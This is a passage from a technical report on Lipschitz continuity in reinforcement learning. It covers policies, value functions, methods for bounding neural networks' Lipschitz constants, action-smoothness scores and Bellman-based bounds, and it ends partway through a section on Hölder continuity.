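# Lipschitz continuity of neural-network policies and value functions in reinforcement learning

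## What a Lipschitz policy and a Lipschitz value function are

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input. The smallest such multiple is the function's Lipschitz constant. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from reward by trial and error, researchers apply the idea mainly to the policy, which picks actions, and the value function, which estimates future reward. Both are now usually neural networks. Advocates of small constants expect the learned controller to be less sensitive to sensor noise, cope better with situations absent from training, and need less experience to learn.

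### Reinforcement learning in outline

An agent, such as the control program of a walking robot, acts on an environment in discrete steps. At each step it receives the state s (such as joint angles and velocities), chooses an action a (targets for the motors), and receives a numerical reward r and the next state s′. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ satisfies 0 ≤ γ < 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, and a reward of 1 at every step gives a return of 100.

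A policy π maps each state to an action (a deterministic policy) or to a probability distribution over actions (a stochastic one). Two functions describe how good a policy is. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. V(s) is therefore the average of Q(s, a) over the actions that the policy picks in s. Because the return after one step is itself a return, Q satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation:

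Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ], where a′ is the policy's action in s′.

Most learning methods use this recursion. After every step, Q-learning moves its estimate of Q(s, a) a little way towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the next actions a′. *Smoothness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Action Spaces* (Asadi, 2020) explains the method from first principles. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network stores the estimate. One design takes the state as input and returns one number per action, which works when there are few actions. Another takes the state and action together and returns a single number. This design can handle continuous actions such as torques, but finding the best action then requires maximising a complicated function at every step.

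Actor-critic methods avoid that search by training a second network. The critic estimates V or Q, and the actor is the policy. Training shifts the actor's parameters towards actions with higher estimated values, so the critic's errors carry over to the actor. If estimation error puts a false peak to the left of the correct action in one state and to the right of it in the neighbouring state, the actor learns to jump between the two peaks. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, attribute the jitter of learned robot controllers to errors in the estimated value function, which produce extreme outputs that observation noise then turns into shaking.

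### The Lipschitz constant, global and local

A function f is L-Lipschitz if d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L · d(x, x′) for all x and x′, where each d is a distance on the relevant space. For a function of one variable, the smallest such L is the steepest slope of any straight line joining two points of the graph. The line 3x + 2 has constant 3. The absolute value has constant 1 even though it has no derivative at 0, so a Lipschitz function can have kinks. The square root on the interval from 0 to 1 is continuous but not Lipschitz, because the line from 0 to x has slope 1/√x, which is 10 at x = 0.01 and 100 at x = 0.0001, and no finite L bounds it. A step from 0 to 1 is not even continuous, and two points at distance ε on either side of it give a ratio of 1/(2ε), which grows without bound as ε shrinks.

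For a function with several inputs and outputs, the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) takes the place of the slope. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change in the input. The Lipschitz constant over a convex region equals the largest spectral norm in that region, because the change in output between x and x′ is the sum of the small changes along the straight line between them. The same rule holds for networks with kinks, such as those built with rectified linear units, if we exclude the points where the derivative does not exist.

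Asadi shows that matrix multiplication, vector addition and the rectified linear unit are all Lipschitz, and that composing Lipschitz functions gives a Lipschitz function whose constant is at most the product of their constants. *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) applies the same argument to policies and critics. Almost any ordinary network is therefore Lipschitz, so calling a policy Lipschitz conveys very little. The size of the constant is what matters, and the product of the layers' constants can badly overstate it. A critic network is Lipschitz even when the true value function it estimates is not.

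A single Lipschitz constant for the whole state space is a crude description of a function. Take a controller that balances a pole and outputs 20x, cut off at the motor's limits of −1 and 1, where x is the pole's angle in radians. Its global constant is 20, but beyond 0.05 radians the output is flat, so the constant there is 0. If a designer caps the global constant at 5, the controller can't reach full power until 0.2 radians, and the pole may have fallen by then. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, point out that one global constant cannot suit every region and can rule out the optimal policy. This is why researchers are interested in the local Lipschitz constant, which covers only pairs of inputs within a neighbourhood of a given point. For example, the function x² has no global constant on the real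 line, but it has a local one around every point, such as 2 on the interval from −1 to 1 and 20 on the interval from −10 to 10.

### Which distance between states

The Lipschitz constant is a ratio of two distances, so it is defined only once both distances have been chosen, and it can change with the units. For example, a policy that computes a = 2x + 0.5v from a position x in metres and a velocity v in metres per second has a constant of √(2² + 0.5²), about 2.06, under the Euclidean distance. If the position is instead recorded in centimetres, the same policy becomes a = 0.02x + 0.5v and its constant drops to about 0.50, though the robot behaves exactly as before. Most training code rescales observations before they reach the network, often by a running estimate of their spread, so the constants of two networks are comparable only if the rescaling is the same or the comparison accounts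 for it.

Whether a function is Lipschitz at all depends on how distance between states is defined. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) describes two extremes. If all distinct states are at distance 1 from each other, every bounded function is Lipschitz, and if all states are at distance 0, only constant functions are. Useful distances fall in between. Le Lan et al. favour those that reflect behaviour, such as bisimulation metrics, under which two states are close when the same actions lead to similar rewards and similar next states. Experiments on neural-network policies mostly use Euclidean distance between sensor vectors, which is convenient, but two camera images can differ in only a few pixels and still require opposite actions.

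Even once the distances are chosen, a single Lipschitz constant describes only the most sensitive direction. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (He and Nakamura, 2026) replaces it with a matrix that sets a separate limit for each direction, and gives these limits a physical meaning. On the paper's humanoid robots, the policy outputs target joint positions, and a fixed low-level controller pulls each joint towards its target like a spring with stiffness K. If J is the policy's Jacobian with respect to the joint positions, α is the scale of its actions and I is the identity matrix, a small push on the joints meets an effective stiffness of about K(I − αJ). The robot is softer than the spring when the policy moves its targets in the direction of the push. If the policy's Lipschitz constant is zero, the targets don't move and the robot is exactly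 as stiff as the low-level controller, so the smoothest policy is not the most compliant.

### Which distance between actions

For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the distance between two outputs is the distance between two actions. A stochastic policy outputs distributions, and there the literature uses several measures that disagree sharply:

- The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.
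- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It cannot exceed 1.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. It has no upper limit and changes if one swaps the distributions, so it is not a distance in the strict sense.

Maran, Metelli and Restelli (2022), in *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions*, plot three pairs of Gaussian distributions. Two pairs have a Wasserstein distance of 1, but their total variation is about 0.38 and about 1. The third pair has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.4, and its total variation is also about 1. Once two narrow curves stop overlapping, total variation is at its maximum and no longer reflects how far apart they are. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based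 Reinforcement Learning*, give a starker example, which concerns predicted states but applies equally to actions. A process randomly adds or subtracts a number c₁, and a model of it adds or subtracts c₂. If c₁ and c₂ differ at all, the KL divergence is infinite and the total variation is 1, while the Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

For deterministic policies, the Wasserstein distance reduces to the distance between the actions, whereas total variation is 1 whenever the actions differ. On a connected state space, a deterministic policy whose action varies with the state therefore cannot be Lipschitz in total variation, however slowly the action changes. Pirotta, Restelli and Bascetta (2015), in *Policy gradient in Lipschitz Markov Decision Processes*, chose the Wasserstein distance because it imposes a weaker condition.

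Measures based on probability ratios also depend on both the policy's slope and its randomness. For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation σ and means a distance Δ apart, the KL divergence is Δ²/(2σ²). At Δ = 1 it is 0.5 when σ = 1 and 50 when σ = 0.1, while the Wasserstein distance stays at 1. A policy that becomes less random during training therefore looks rougher by KL divergence even if its average action has not changed. He and Nakamura note that many training methods for stochastic policies penalise the gradient of the action's log-probability with respect to the observation. This gradient also depends on randomness, since for a Gaussian policy with fixed σ its typical size is the Jacobian's size divided by σ. The choice of measure also affects training. Kobayashi and Yamanaka criticised an earlier penalty based on the Hellinger distance, which also has a maximum of 1, because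 its gradient vanishes when action distributions are already far apart and most need smoothing. They used a form of KL divergence instead.

### What varies in Q

V depends only on the state, but Q also depends on the action, so "Q is Lipschitz" can mean that Q changes slowly with the state, with the action, or with both. Pirotta and colleagues let both vary and add the state and action distances. *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* (2019) also lets both vary, assuming a single distance over state-action pairs. Asadi, Misra and Littman hold the action fixed, vary the state, and take the worst case over actions.

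A policy and its value function can have very different Lipschitz constants. For example, if the reward is −|a − 10s| and γ = 0, Q equals the reward and has slope 1 in the action and slope 10 in the state. The best policy is a = 10s, which has constant 10, but V under that policy is 0 everywhere. The constants of Q and the policy, L_Q and L_π, give only an upper bound on the constant of V. Moving from s to s′ changes Q both directly and through the policy's new action, so the constant of V is at most L_Q(1 + L_π). In this example the bound is 110, although the true constant is 0.

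The slope of Q in the action matters most to the actor, which follows it to increase Q. It also determines how much return a wrong action loses. Maran and colleagues prove that if one policy imitates another, the loss of return is at most L_Q/(1 − γ) times the average Wasserstein distance between their action distributions. The proof uses only the slope of Q in the action. Whether the true Q of a given task has a finite Lipschitz constant depends on the environment, and the condition is demanding.

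### Discrete actions

Many tasks, including video games, have a small, discrete set of actions. Le Lan and colleagues prove that a continuous deterministic policy from a connected state space to a discrete set of actions must be constant. Continuity makes the set of states assigned to each action open, and a connected space cannot be split into disjoint, nonempty open sets, so every state must have the same action. A policy that pushes a cart left for s < 0 and right for s > 0 is a step function, and no training method can make it Lipschitz across s = 0.

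The scores that determine the action can be Lipschitz even when the choice of action is not. Suppose the network gives "left" the score −s and "right" the score s. Both scores have Lipschitz constant 1, and the jump comes only from comparing them. If each score has constant L and the highest exceeds the second highest by a margin m, the chosen action cannot change until the state has moved by at least m/(2L), because the highest score can fall and the others can rise by at most L per unit of distance. This guaranteed distance shrinks to zero as the state approaches the boundary between actions, because m does too.

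Randomising the choice restores continuity, but the policy's Lipschitz constant grows without limit as the policy becomes deterministic. If the agent picks "right" with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2s/τ)), the steepest slope of that probability is 1/(2τ), which is 5 for τ = 0.1 and 50 for τ = 0.01.

### Four properties that go by the name of smoothness

Papers on learned control use "smooth" for at least four properties. The simple one-parameter policy π(s) = θs has a different number for each.

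| Property | What must stay small | Value for π(s) = θs |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth in the state | Change of action per unit change of state, with the parameters fixed | Size of θ |
| Smooth over time | Change of action from one step to the next | Size of θ times the distance the state moves in one step |
| Smooth in the parameters | Change of action per unit change of θ, in a fixed state | Size of s |
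| Lipschitz gradient in the parameters | Change of the derivative with respect to θ, per unit change of θ | 0, because the derivative is s for every θ |

Kwak and Hwang distinguish spatial smoothness from temporal smoothness. A small Lipschitz constant with respect to the state limits the change in action per step only in proportion to the change in state, so a fast-moving robot can have a smooth policy and rapidly changing actions. Sampling also adds jitter. A stochastic policy that outputs the same wide distribution in every state has a Lipschitz constant of 0, but its sampled actions still vary widely from step to step. Conversely, a policy can produce smooth sequences of actions in every test run and be extremely steep in states that the runs never reached, so a record of its actions alone cannot establish its Lipschitz constant.

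Pirotta and colleagues use smoothness in the parameters to bound how much a learning update to the policy can change the expected return. As the example shows, the Lipschitz constant in the parameters grows with the size of the state, so proofs usually assume that states stay within a bounded region. *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) lists separate constants for the same policy in its parameters, in the state and in time, and also assumes a Lipschitz gradient in the parameters. The constant in time limits how much the policy changes with its time input when the state is fixed, which is different from how much the action changes along a trajectory.

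In optimisation theory, a smooth function is one whose gradient is Lipschitz. This condition limits the function's curvature, while Lipschitz continuity of the function itself limits its slope. Neither condition implies the other, since |x| is Lipschitz with constant 1 but its derivative jumps at 0, and x² is not Lipschitz on the real line even though its derivative is, with constant 2. Pirotta and colleagues use the gradient condition to find a safe step size. If the gradient of the return is Lipschitz in the policy's parameters, one can compute how far to move along it and still be sure of an improvement. This does not limit how much a trained policy's actions change in response to sensor noise. Asadi uses "smoothness" to mean Lipschitz continuity itself, and in the rest of this report the word on its own means a small Lipschitz constant with respect to the network's input.

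### Why small constants sound useful

By definition, if an observation is wrong by δ, a policy with Lipschitz constant L chooses an action that is wrong by at most Lδ. Kwak and Hwang give this robustness as the reason for wanting a low constant. However, the bound holds for a single decision, and a wrong action also changes the states that follow.

The argument that Lipschitz continuity helps generalisation starts from the idea that nearby states have similar values, which *Learning to Control in Metric Space with Optimal Regret* states explicitly. If a value network has Lipschitz constant L, its values for a familiar state and a new state at distance d can differ by at most Ld. This limit helps if the true value function changes about as slowly between states, and does harm if it changes much faster.

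A function with a smaller Lipschitz constant can also be learned from fewer samples. Knowing an L-Lipschitz function exactly at a set of points determines it to within ε everywhere if every state is within ε/L of one of those points. In n dimensions, the number of points needed grows like (L/ε)ⁿ, so halving L in ten dimensions cuts it by a factor of about a thousand. However, a reinforcement learner never observes exact values, only rewards and its own changing estimates. L here is also the Lipschitz constant of the true function, which a penalty on the network cannot reduce.

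## Measuring the Lipschitz constant of a network

For a policy such as a = 2x + 0.5v, the Lipschitz constant follows directly from the formula. A trained policy or critic has thousands of weights, and its steepest slope could lie anywhere in the state space, so researchers bound the constant from above and below. An upper bound is a number that the slope never exceeds, and a guarantee requires one. A lower estimate is a slope that the network reaches in at least one state. It can show that a network is rough, but it can't show that the network is smooth, however many states are checked, because the slope may be steeper in a state that wasn't checked.

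### The layer-product bound

A feedforward network alternates matrix multiplications with a simple function applied to each number separately, most often the rectified linear unit, relu(z) = max(0, z). With two layers it computes f(x) = W₂ relu(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. The composition rule from the previous section bounds its constant by the product of the constants of these steps. Multiplying by a matrix W has constant ‖W‖, its spectral norm. Adding b₁ or b₂ has constant 1, and so does the rectifier, because its slope is 0 or 1. For K layers this gives

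L ≤ ‖W_K‖ · … · ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) also derives this layer-product bound for convolutional layers. The bound takes little computation, since power iteration can estimate the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix W. Power iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by WᵀW, rescales it to length 1 and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most. The estimate approaches the spectral norm from below, so with too few iterations the product may not be a true upper bound.

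The product of spectral norms can also be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. The network relu(x) + relu(−x) computes |x|. Its first matrix is the column (1, −1) and its second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √2, so the bound is 2, while the true constant is 1. Ten such blocks composed in sequence still compute |x|, because the absolute value of a nonnegative number is the number itself, so the true constant is still 1, but the bound grows to 2¹⁰ = 1024. Merging each block's last matrix with the next block's first matrix leaves the bound unchanged, since the merged matrix has spectral norm 2.

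The bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is aligned, after the rectifiers, with the direction that the next layer stretches most. In *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, Scaman and Virmaux (2018) calculated how much the bound typically overestimates the Lipschitz constant in an idealised case where each matrix has one dominant direction and these directions are random. In that case, each layer of rectifiers makes the bound too large by a factor of about π, or roughly 100 in total for five matrices with four layers of rectifiers between them. Designers can avoid much of this overestimate by building networks from special layers with a known bound. Standard transformers have no finite product bound because their attention layers multiply parts of the input by each other.

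### Why exact computation is hard

A network of rectifiers is linear wherever the same units are active, so its Lipschitz constant is the largest spectral norm among its linear pieces. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible on-off patterns, and it is not obvious which occur. Scaman and Virmaux proved that even for two layers, deciding whether the constant is below a given number is NP-hard. They showed that a method for this problem could also be used to maximise a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard. Therefore, unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the size of the network.

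This result concerns the worst case, and the constant is much easier to compute for networks with few inputs. For example, 100 rectifiers in one hidden layer can divide a two-dimensional input space into at most 5,051 regions, far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰. Scaman and Virmaux consider a simple grid search efficient up to about five inputs, which is enough for a cart balancing a pole, with its four state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, the cart needs 10⁸ evaluations, but a robot with 48 sensor readings would need 10⁹⁶.

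### Tighter bounds for the whole input space

The layer product leaves out how rectifiers behave. If the input of a rectifier changes by p and its output by q, then q lies between 0 and p, which is equivalent to q(p − q) ≥ 0. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey et al., 2019) bases a method called LipSDP on this inequality. LipSDP looks for nonnegative weights, one per unit, with which the inequalities together imply ‖Δf‖² ≤ ρ‖Δx‖², where Δx is the change in the network's input and Δf the change in its output. The square root of ρ is a proven upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the smallest ρ is a semidefinite program, a convex problem over matrices that standard solvers can solve to the global optimum.

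For |x| the argument fits on one line. Let the input change by d and the two rectifier outputs by u and v. Then

d² − (u + v)² = (d − u + v)² + 2u(d − u) + 2v(−d − v).

The first term on the right is a square, and the other two are nonnegative by the inequality above. So |u + v| ≤ |d|, and the bound is exactly 1. Bounding each of the ten blocks this way and multiplying the bounds also gives 1, whereas the layer product gave 1024.

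LipSDP can still overestimate the constant because its calculation ignores the biases (b₁ and b₂ above). For example, relu(x) − relu(−x) is just x, with constant 1, but LipSDP returns 2. With the same weights and different biases, relu(x + 1) − relu(1 − x) has slope 2 between −1 and 1, where both units are active. Any upper bound that ignores the biases must therefore be at least 2 for both functions.

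On a nine-core processor, Fazlyab and colleagues took about 5 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a network with 500 units in one hidden layer, and about 12 minutes for one with 3,000. They also bounded a network of 500 layers and 50,000 units in about 12 minutes by splitting it into five-layer pieces and multiplying the pieces' bounds, which reintroduces some of the looseness of the layer product. Policies for simulated robots often have two hidden layers with at most a few hundred units each, so bounding one after training is practical, but repeating a five-second calculation at each of a million training updates would take about two months.

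The 2019 paper also proposed a variant that couples pairs of units and was intended to be more accurate, but its bounds can be invalid. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample, a network with two hidden units that approximates a cosine. The network's true Lipschitz constant is about 1, but any positive number satisfies the coupled variant's conditions for a bound. The version used above, with a separate weight for each unit, remains valid.

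Later work has mainly reduced the computation needed to solve the semidefinite program. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the program's one large matrix constraint into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which loses no accuracy and helps most in deep networks. In *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools*, Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer (2024) work through the network layer by layer and also handle convolutional, pooling and residual layers. They tested the method on classifiers for small images and described scaling to deep state-of-the-art networks as an open problem. The systematic review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still uses the 2019 formulation to explain convex relaxation.

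Polynomial optimisation instead starts from the network's derivative, which by the chain rule is a polynomial in the slopes of the units. For a network that computes |x| with two rectifiers, the derivative is s₁ − s₂, where s₁ and s₂ are the rectifiers' slopes and lie between 0 and 1. It never exceeds 1, because 1 − (s₁ − s₂) = (1 − s₁) + s₂ and both terms on the right are nonnegative. *Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Neural Networks via Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (Latorre, Rolland and Cevher, 2020) presents LiPopt, a method that searches for the smallest bound with a proof of this kind, using products of such terms up to a chosen degree. The search is a linear program, and a higher degree gives a tighter bound but a much larger program. For handwritten digits and a single hidden layer of 100 units, the general version has about 1.5 million terms at degree 2 and 930 million at degree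 3.

LiPopt is much harder to apply to a dense network than to a sparse one of the same size, because units that do not interact need no joint terms. Latorre and colleagues trained a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and removed 95% of its weights without losing accuracy. They measured distance between inputs by the largest change in any pixel. For one of the ten outputs, the steepest point they sampled gave a lower bound of 84.2. LiPopt gave upper bounds of 94.6 at degree 3 and 88.3 at degree 4, compared with 98.8 from a semidefinite relaxation and 691.5 from the layer product. The true constant for that output is therefore between 84.2 and 88.3.

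### Bounds around one state

A controller designer often needs to know only how the policy reacts near a particular state. Interval arithmetic can provide this information with about as much computation as running the network once. It takes an interval for each input and computes the resulting interval for every unit, layer by layer. A rectifier has slope 1 throughout the neighbourhood if its input interval lies entirely above 0, and slope 0 if the interval lies entirely below 0.

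The pole-balancing controller from the previous section, which outputs 20x cut off at −1 and 1, is the network relu(20x + 1) − relu(20x − 1) − 1. Its layer-product bound is 40 and its true global constant is 20. For angles between 0.08 and 0.12 radians, both rectifiers have positive inputs, so the slope is 20 − 20 = 0 and the local constant is 0. For angles between 0.04 and 0.16 radians, the second rectifier's input ranges from −0.2 to 2.2, so its slope could be 0 or 1 and the bound is 20 again. Local bounds are therefore most useful in small neighbourhoods. Latorre and colleagues fed such intervals into LiPopt and, on random networks with one or two hidden layers, obtained local bounds clearly below the global ones.

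Intervals become looser from layer to layer because they treat units that share an input as independent. If x lies between −1 and 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic allows their sum to reach 2. A convex relaxation bounds each unit by a linear function of x. On this range, relu(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and relu(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds shows that the sum, which equals |x|, is at most 1, its exact maximum. Tracking linear bounds through the layers takes more computation than tracking intervals. Both techniques can also bound the range of actions around a state directly, without a Lipschitz constant, and some methods for training robust policies use them this way.

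### Lower estimates from sampled states

The simplest measurement is to compute the Jacobian in many states and report its largest spectral norm, which is a lower bound on the true constant. For a policy with 48 inputs and 12 outputs, each Jacobian has 576 entries and takes a fraction of a second to compute. The amount of computation becomes a problem for large image classifiers. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, calculated that this measurement on all 1.2 million ImageNet images would take almost as much computation as training the classifier.

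Estimating the Lipschitz constant from samples gives no guarantee about the network's slope between them. The network relu(1000x − 500) − relu(1000x − 501) is 0 up to x = 0.5, rises to 1 at x = 0.501 and then stays at 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 1000, the slope of the ramp. If we draw 1,000 states uniformly at random between 0 and 1, there is a 37% chance that they all miss the ramp, and the estimate, the largest slope at any sample, is then 0. Comparing the outputs of neighbouring samples would reveal this ramp but could still miss a narrow bump that returns to 0.

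Searching for steep states can miss much steeper ones. The Jacobian of a rectifier network is constant within each linear piece, so gradient ascent on the slope has no gradient to follow. Scaman and Virmaux tried simulated annealing, a random search that accepts fewer worsening moves over time, on a ten-layer network with two inputs. The largest slope it found was 5.77, even though one of the data points had a slope of 10.04 and a grid search found 17.1.

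In reinforcement learning, the obvious samples are the states that the policy has visited. If a walking robot never stumbles in simulation, the samples include no states from the middle of a fall, even though a push may put the robot in one. Because the estimate covers only visited states, it can change when the floor or the payload changes, even if the network stays the same. Some papers report the average Jacobian norm instead of the maximum, and the average can be far lower. Khromov and Singh warn that the average alone cannot support claims about the Lipschitz constant.

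### How far apart the estimates are

Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with 20 units per layer on two-input data, for which a grid search closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant. SeqLip, their refinement of the layer product, accounts for the rectifiers between each pair of neighbouring weight matrices before multiplying.

| Layers | Layer product | SeqLip | Grid search | Largest Jacobian norm on the data |
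|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 4.36 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 | 6.77 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 10.04 |

The upper bounds loosen quickly with depth, while the lower estimates stay within a factor of two of the grid search. Khromov and Singh found the same pattern in a small classifier with two inputs. The largest Jacobian norm on its training data was 135.8, sampling a million points raised this to 144.2, and the upper bound from the layer product was 389.1. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier, the upper and lower bounds differed by about 40 orders of magnitude, and the upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training.

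To test whether the lower estimate was more realistic, Khromov and Singh took the 1,000 ImageNet images with the largest Jacobian norms in a smaller classifier and blended them to make a million new inputs. The norms rose by less than a factor of two, which is good evidence that the lower estimate describes a network's behaviour on and near its data. The test did not cover other kinds of input, and the experiments involved no reinforcement learning, which Khromov and Singh leave to future work. Most policies are also much shallower than ResNet50, so the first row of the table is probably a better guide to the gap between the two estimates for a policy.

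A loose upper bound is also unreliable for tracking changes in a single network. In a classifier with one hidden layer of 256 units, training multiplied the lower estimate by 63 and the upper bound by 66. With 65,536 units, it multiplied the lower estimate by 40 but the upper bound by only 10, so tracking the upper bound alone would have missed most of the increase.

### Scoring the oscillation of actions

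Robotics papers often measure the recorded actions instead of the network, because rapid changes wear out motors and waste power. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a score based on the fast Fourier transform (FFT), which splits a signal into sine waves of different frequencies:

Sm = (2 / (n f_s)) · (M₁f₁ + M₂f₂ + … + Mₙfₙ)

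Here f_s is the number of actions per second, n is the number of frequency components, and Mᵢ is the amplitude of the component with frequency fᵢ. Lower scores mean smoother actions. Mysore and colleagues weighted the whole spectrum because jitter in neural controllers often spans many frequencies rather than forming a single peak.

Suppose a controller sends 100 actions per second and we record one second, which gives 50 frequency components from 1 to 50 Hz. If the action is a sine wave with amplitude 0.5 and frequency 2 Hz, the score is 2/(50 × 100) × 0.5 × 2 = 0.0004. At 40 Hz it is 0.008, 20 times higher. With amplitudes defined this way, recording the same wave for two seconds doubles the number of components n and halves the score, so only recordings of equal length are comparable.

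Mysore and colleagues point out that scores from different tasks aren't comparable either, and their results show that a controller can have a low score and still perform badly. They trained agents with four standard algorithms and no smoothing. On a pendulum task, two algorithms both scored about 0.0093, but their average returns were −140 and −669. On a simulated four-legged robot, the algorithm with the lowest score, 0.0027, had a return of only 225, while the other three had returns above 3,000.

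The score depends on the closed loop, meaning the policy and its environment together, so a very steep policy can score well when the state varies little and slowly. If the state under the policy a = 100s oscillates with amplitude 0.001 at 1 Hz, the action has amplitude 0.1, and the score over the one-second recording above is 0.00004. The policy a = s has a Lipschitz constant 100 times smaller, but if its state oscillates with amplitude 0.5 at 10 Hz, it scores 0.002, which is 50 times worse. Ignoring any effect on later states, adding sensor noise with amplitude 0.005 at 40 Hz to both would raise the steep policy's score to about 0.008 but increase the gentle policy's score by only 0.00008.

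The environment can also cause oscillation by itself. Let e be the signed distance to a goal, let the policy be a = 1.9e, and let each action reduce the distance by ca. The next distance is then (1 − 1.9c)e. If c = 0.1, the distance shrinks by 19% per step. If c = 1, it is multiplied by −0.9, so the action changes sign at every step. The policy is the same in both cases, with a Lipschitz constant of 1.9. Mysore and colleagues trained agents on a tracking task with c = 1, where the ideal policy is a = e. Without smoothing, the agents learned a policy close to pushing at full strength toward the goal, and they oscillated around it.

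## When true value functions and optimal policies are Lipschitz

A critic should match the true value function, and a policy should come close to an optimal policy. How steep each network should be therefore depends on its target function and cannot be determined from the trained network's slope alone. If the target is very steep or has jumps, a network with a small Lipschitz constant can't match it.

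### A bound from the Bellman equation

Suppose the policy is deterministic and fixed, so that we can treat it as part of the environment. Every state s then has one reward r(s) and one next state F(s), and the Bellman equation becomes V(s) = r(s) + γV(F(s)). Let the reward have Lipschitz constant L_r and the closed-loop dynamics F have constant L. Two trajectories that start a distance d apart are at most Ld apart after one step and Lⁿd apart after n steps, so their rewards at step n differ by at most L_r Lⁿd. Applying the Bellman equation repeatedly adds up these differences, each discounted by γⁿ:

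|V(s) − V(s′)| ≤ L_r d · (1 + γL + (γL)² + …)

If γL is below 1, the sum converges to 1/(1 − γL), so V has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_r/(1 − γL). *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (Harder and Peitz, 2024) proves the same bound for random dynamics. In that setting, L limits how fast the expected distance between two trajectories grows when the same random disturbances act on both.

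The bound is very sensitive to L near the threshold 1/γ. With γ = 0.99 and L_r = 1, it is 100 for L = 1, about 198 for L = 1.005 and 10,000 for L = 1.01. For L = 1.02, γL is 1.0098 and there is no bound. Lowering γ to 0.9 gives a bound of about 12 for L = 1.02.

L applies at every step, so its effect compounds. At 50 steps per second, L = 1.02 lets the distance between two trajectories grow by a factor of 2.7 every second. An uncontrolled one-metre pole with its weight at the tip has an angle from upright that grows by about 6.5% per step at the same step rate, well past the threshold for γ = 0.99.

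Maran and colleagues give an example in which the bound is exact. The state is a number, and each step multiplies it by L and clips it to [−1, 1]. If the reward equals the state, the slope of V at 0 is 1/(1 − γL), or about 7.27 for γ = 0.75 and L = 1.15. There is only one action, so the steepness comes entirely from the environment.

### How the policy enters the bound

In general, L depends on both the environment and the policy. Suppose the next state changes by at most L_s per unit change of state and L_a per unit change of action, and let R_s and R_a be the corresponding constants of the reward. If the policy has constant L_π, the reward's constant is at most R_s + L_π R_a and that of the closed-loop dynamics is at most L_s + L_π L_a. Substituting these into the earlier bound gives

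L_V ≤ (R_s + L_π R_a) / (1 − γ(L_s + L_π L_a)).

A steeper policy can worsen this bound by raising the numerator and lowering the denominator, even when it makes the value function flatter. This is because the formula adds the sizes of the state's direct effect on the next state and its effect through the action, even when the two cancel. An example is the unstable system s′ = 1.05s + 0.1a with reward −|s|. If the policy always outputs 0, then L = 1.05, which is above the threshold for γ = 0.99. The policy a = −s reduces L to 0.95, and V then has a constant of at most 16.8. But the formula gives 1.05 + 0.1 = 1.15 for this policy, and therefore no bound. Flattening the policy to 0 would make its value function steeper, and any policy needs some minimum slope to stabilise an unstable system.

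The Lipschitz bound for the optimal value function does not depend on the policy's Lipschitz constant. Asadi and colleagues start from an arbitrary Lipschitz estimate of Q and repeatedly replace it with the reward plus γ times the expected maximum of Q in the next state. Taking a maximum over actions cannot increase the Lipschitz constant, because if every Q(s, a) changes by at most ε, so does the largest of them. Each new estimate therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most R_s plus γL_s times the old one. If γL_s is below 1, the limit has a constant of at most R_s/(1 − γL_s). *DeepMDP* (2019), a paper on learning compact models of an environment, gives the same bound for the value of the optimal policy without assuming that policy is smooth.

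### Beyond the threshold

When γL exceeds 1, the value function may no longer be Lipschitz, but it can't be arbitrarily rough if the state space is bounded. A function f is Hölder continuous with exponent β, where 0 < β ≤ 1, if |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ A · d(x, x′)ᵝ for some constant A and all x and x′. Lipschitz continuity is the case β = 1. The square root function is not Lipschitz on the interval from 0 to 1, but it is Hölder continuous there with β = 1/2.

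Harder and Peitz prove that if the reward is Lipschitz and γL > 1, V is Hölder continuous with exponent

β = ln(1/γ) / ln L.

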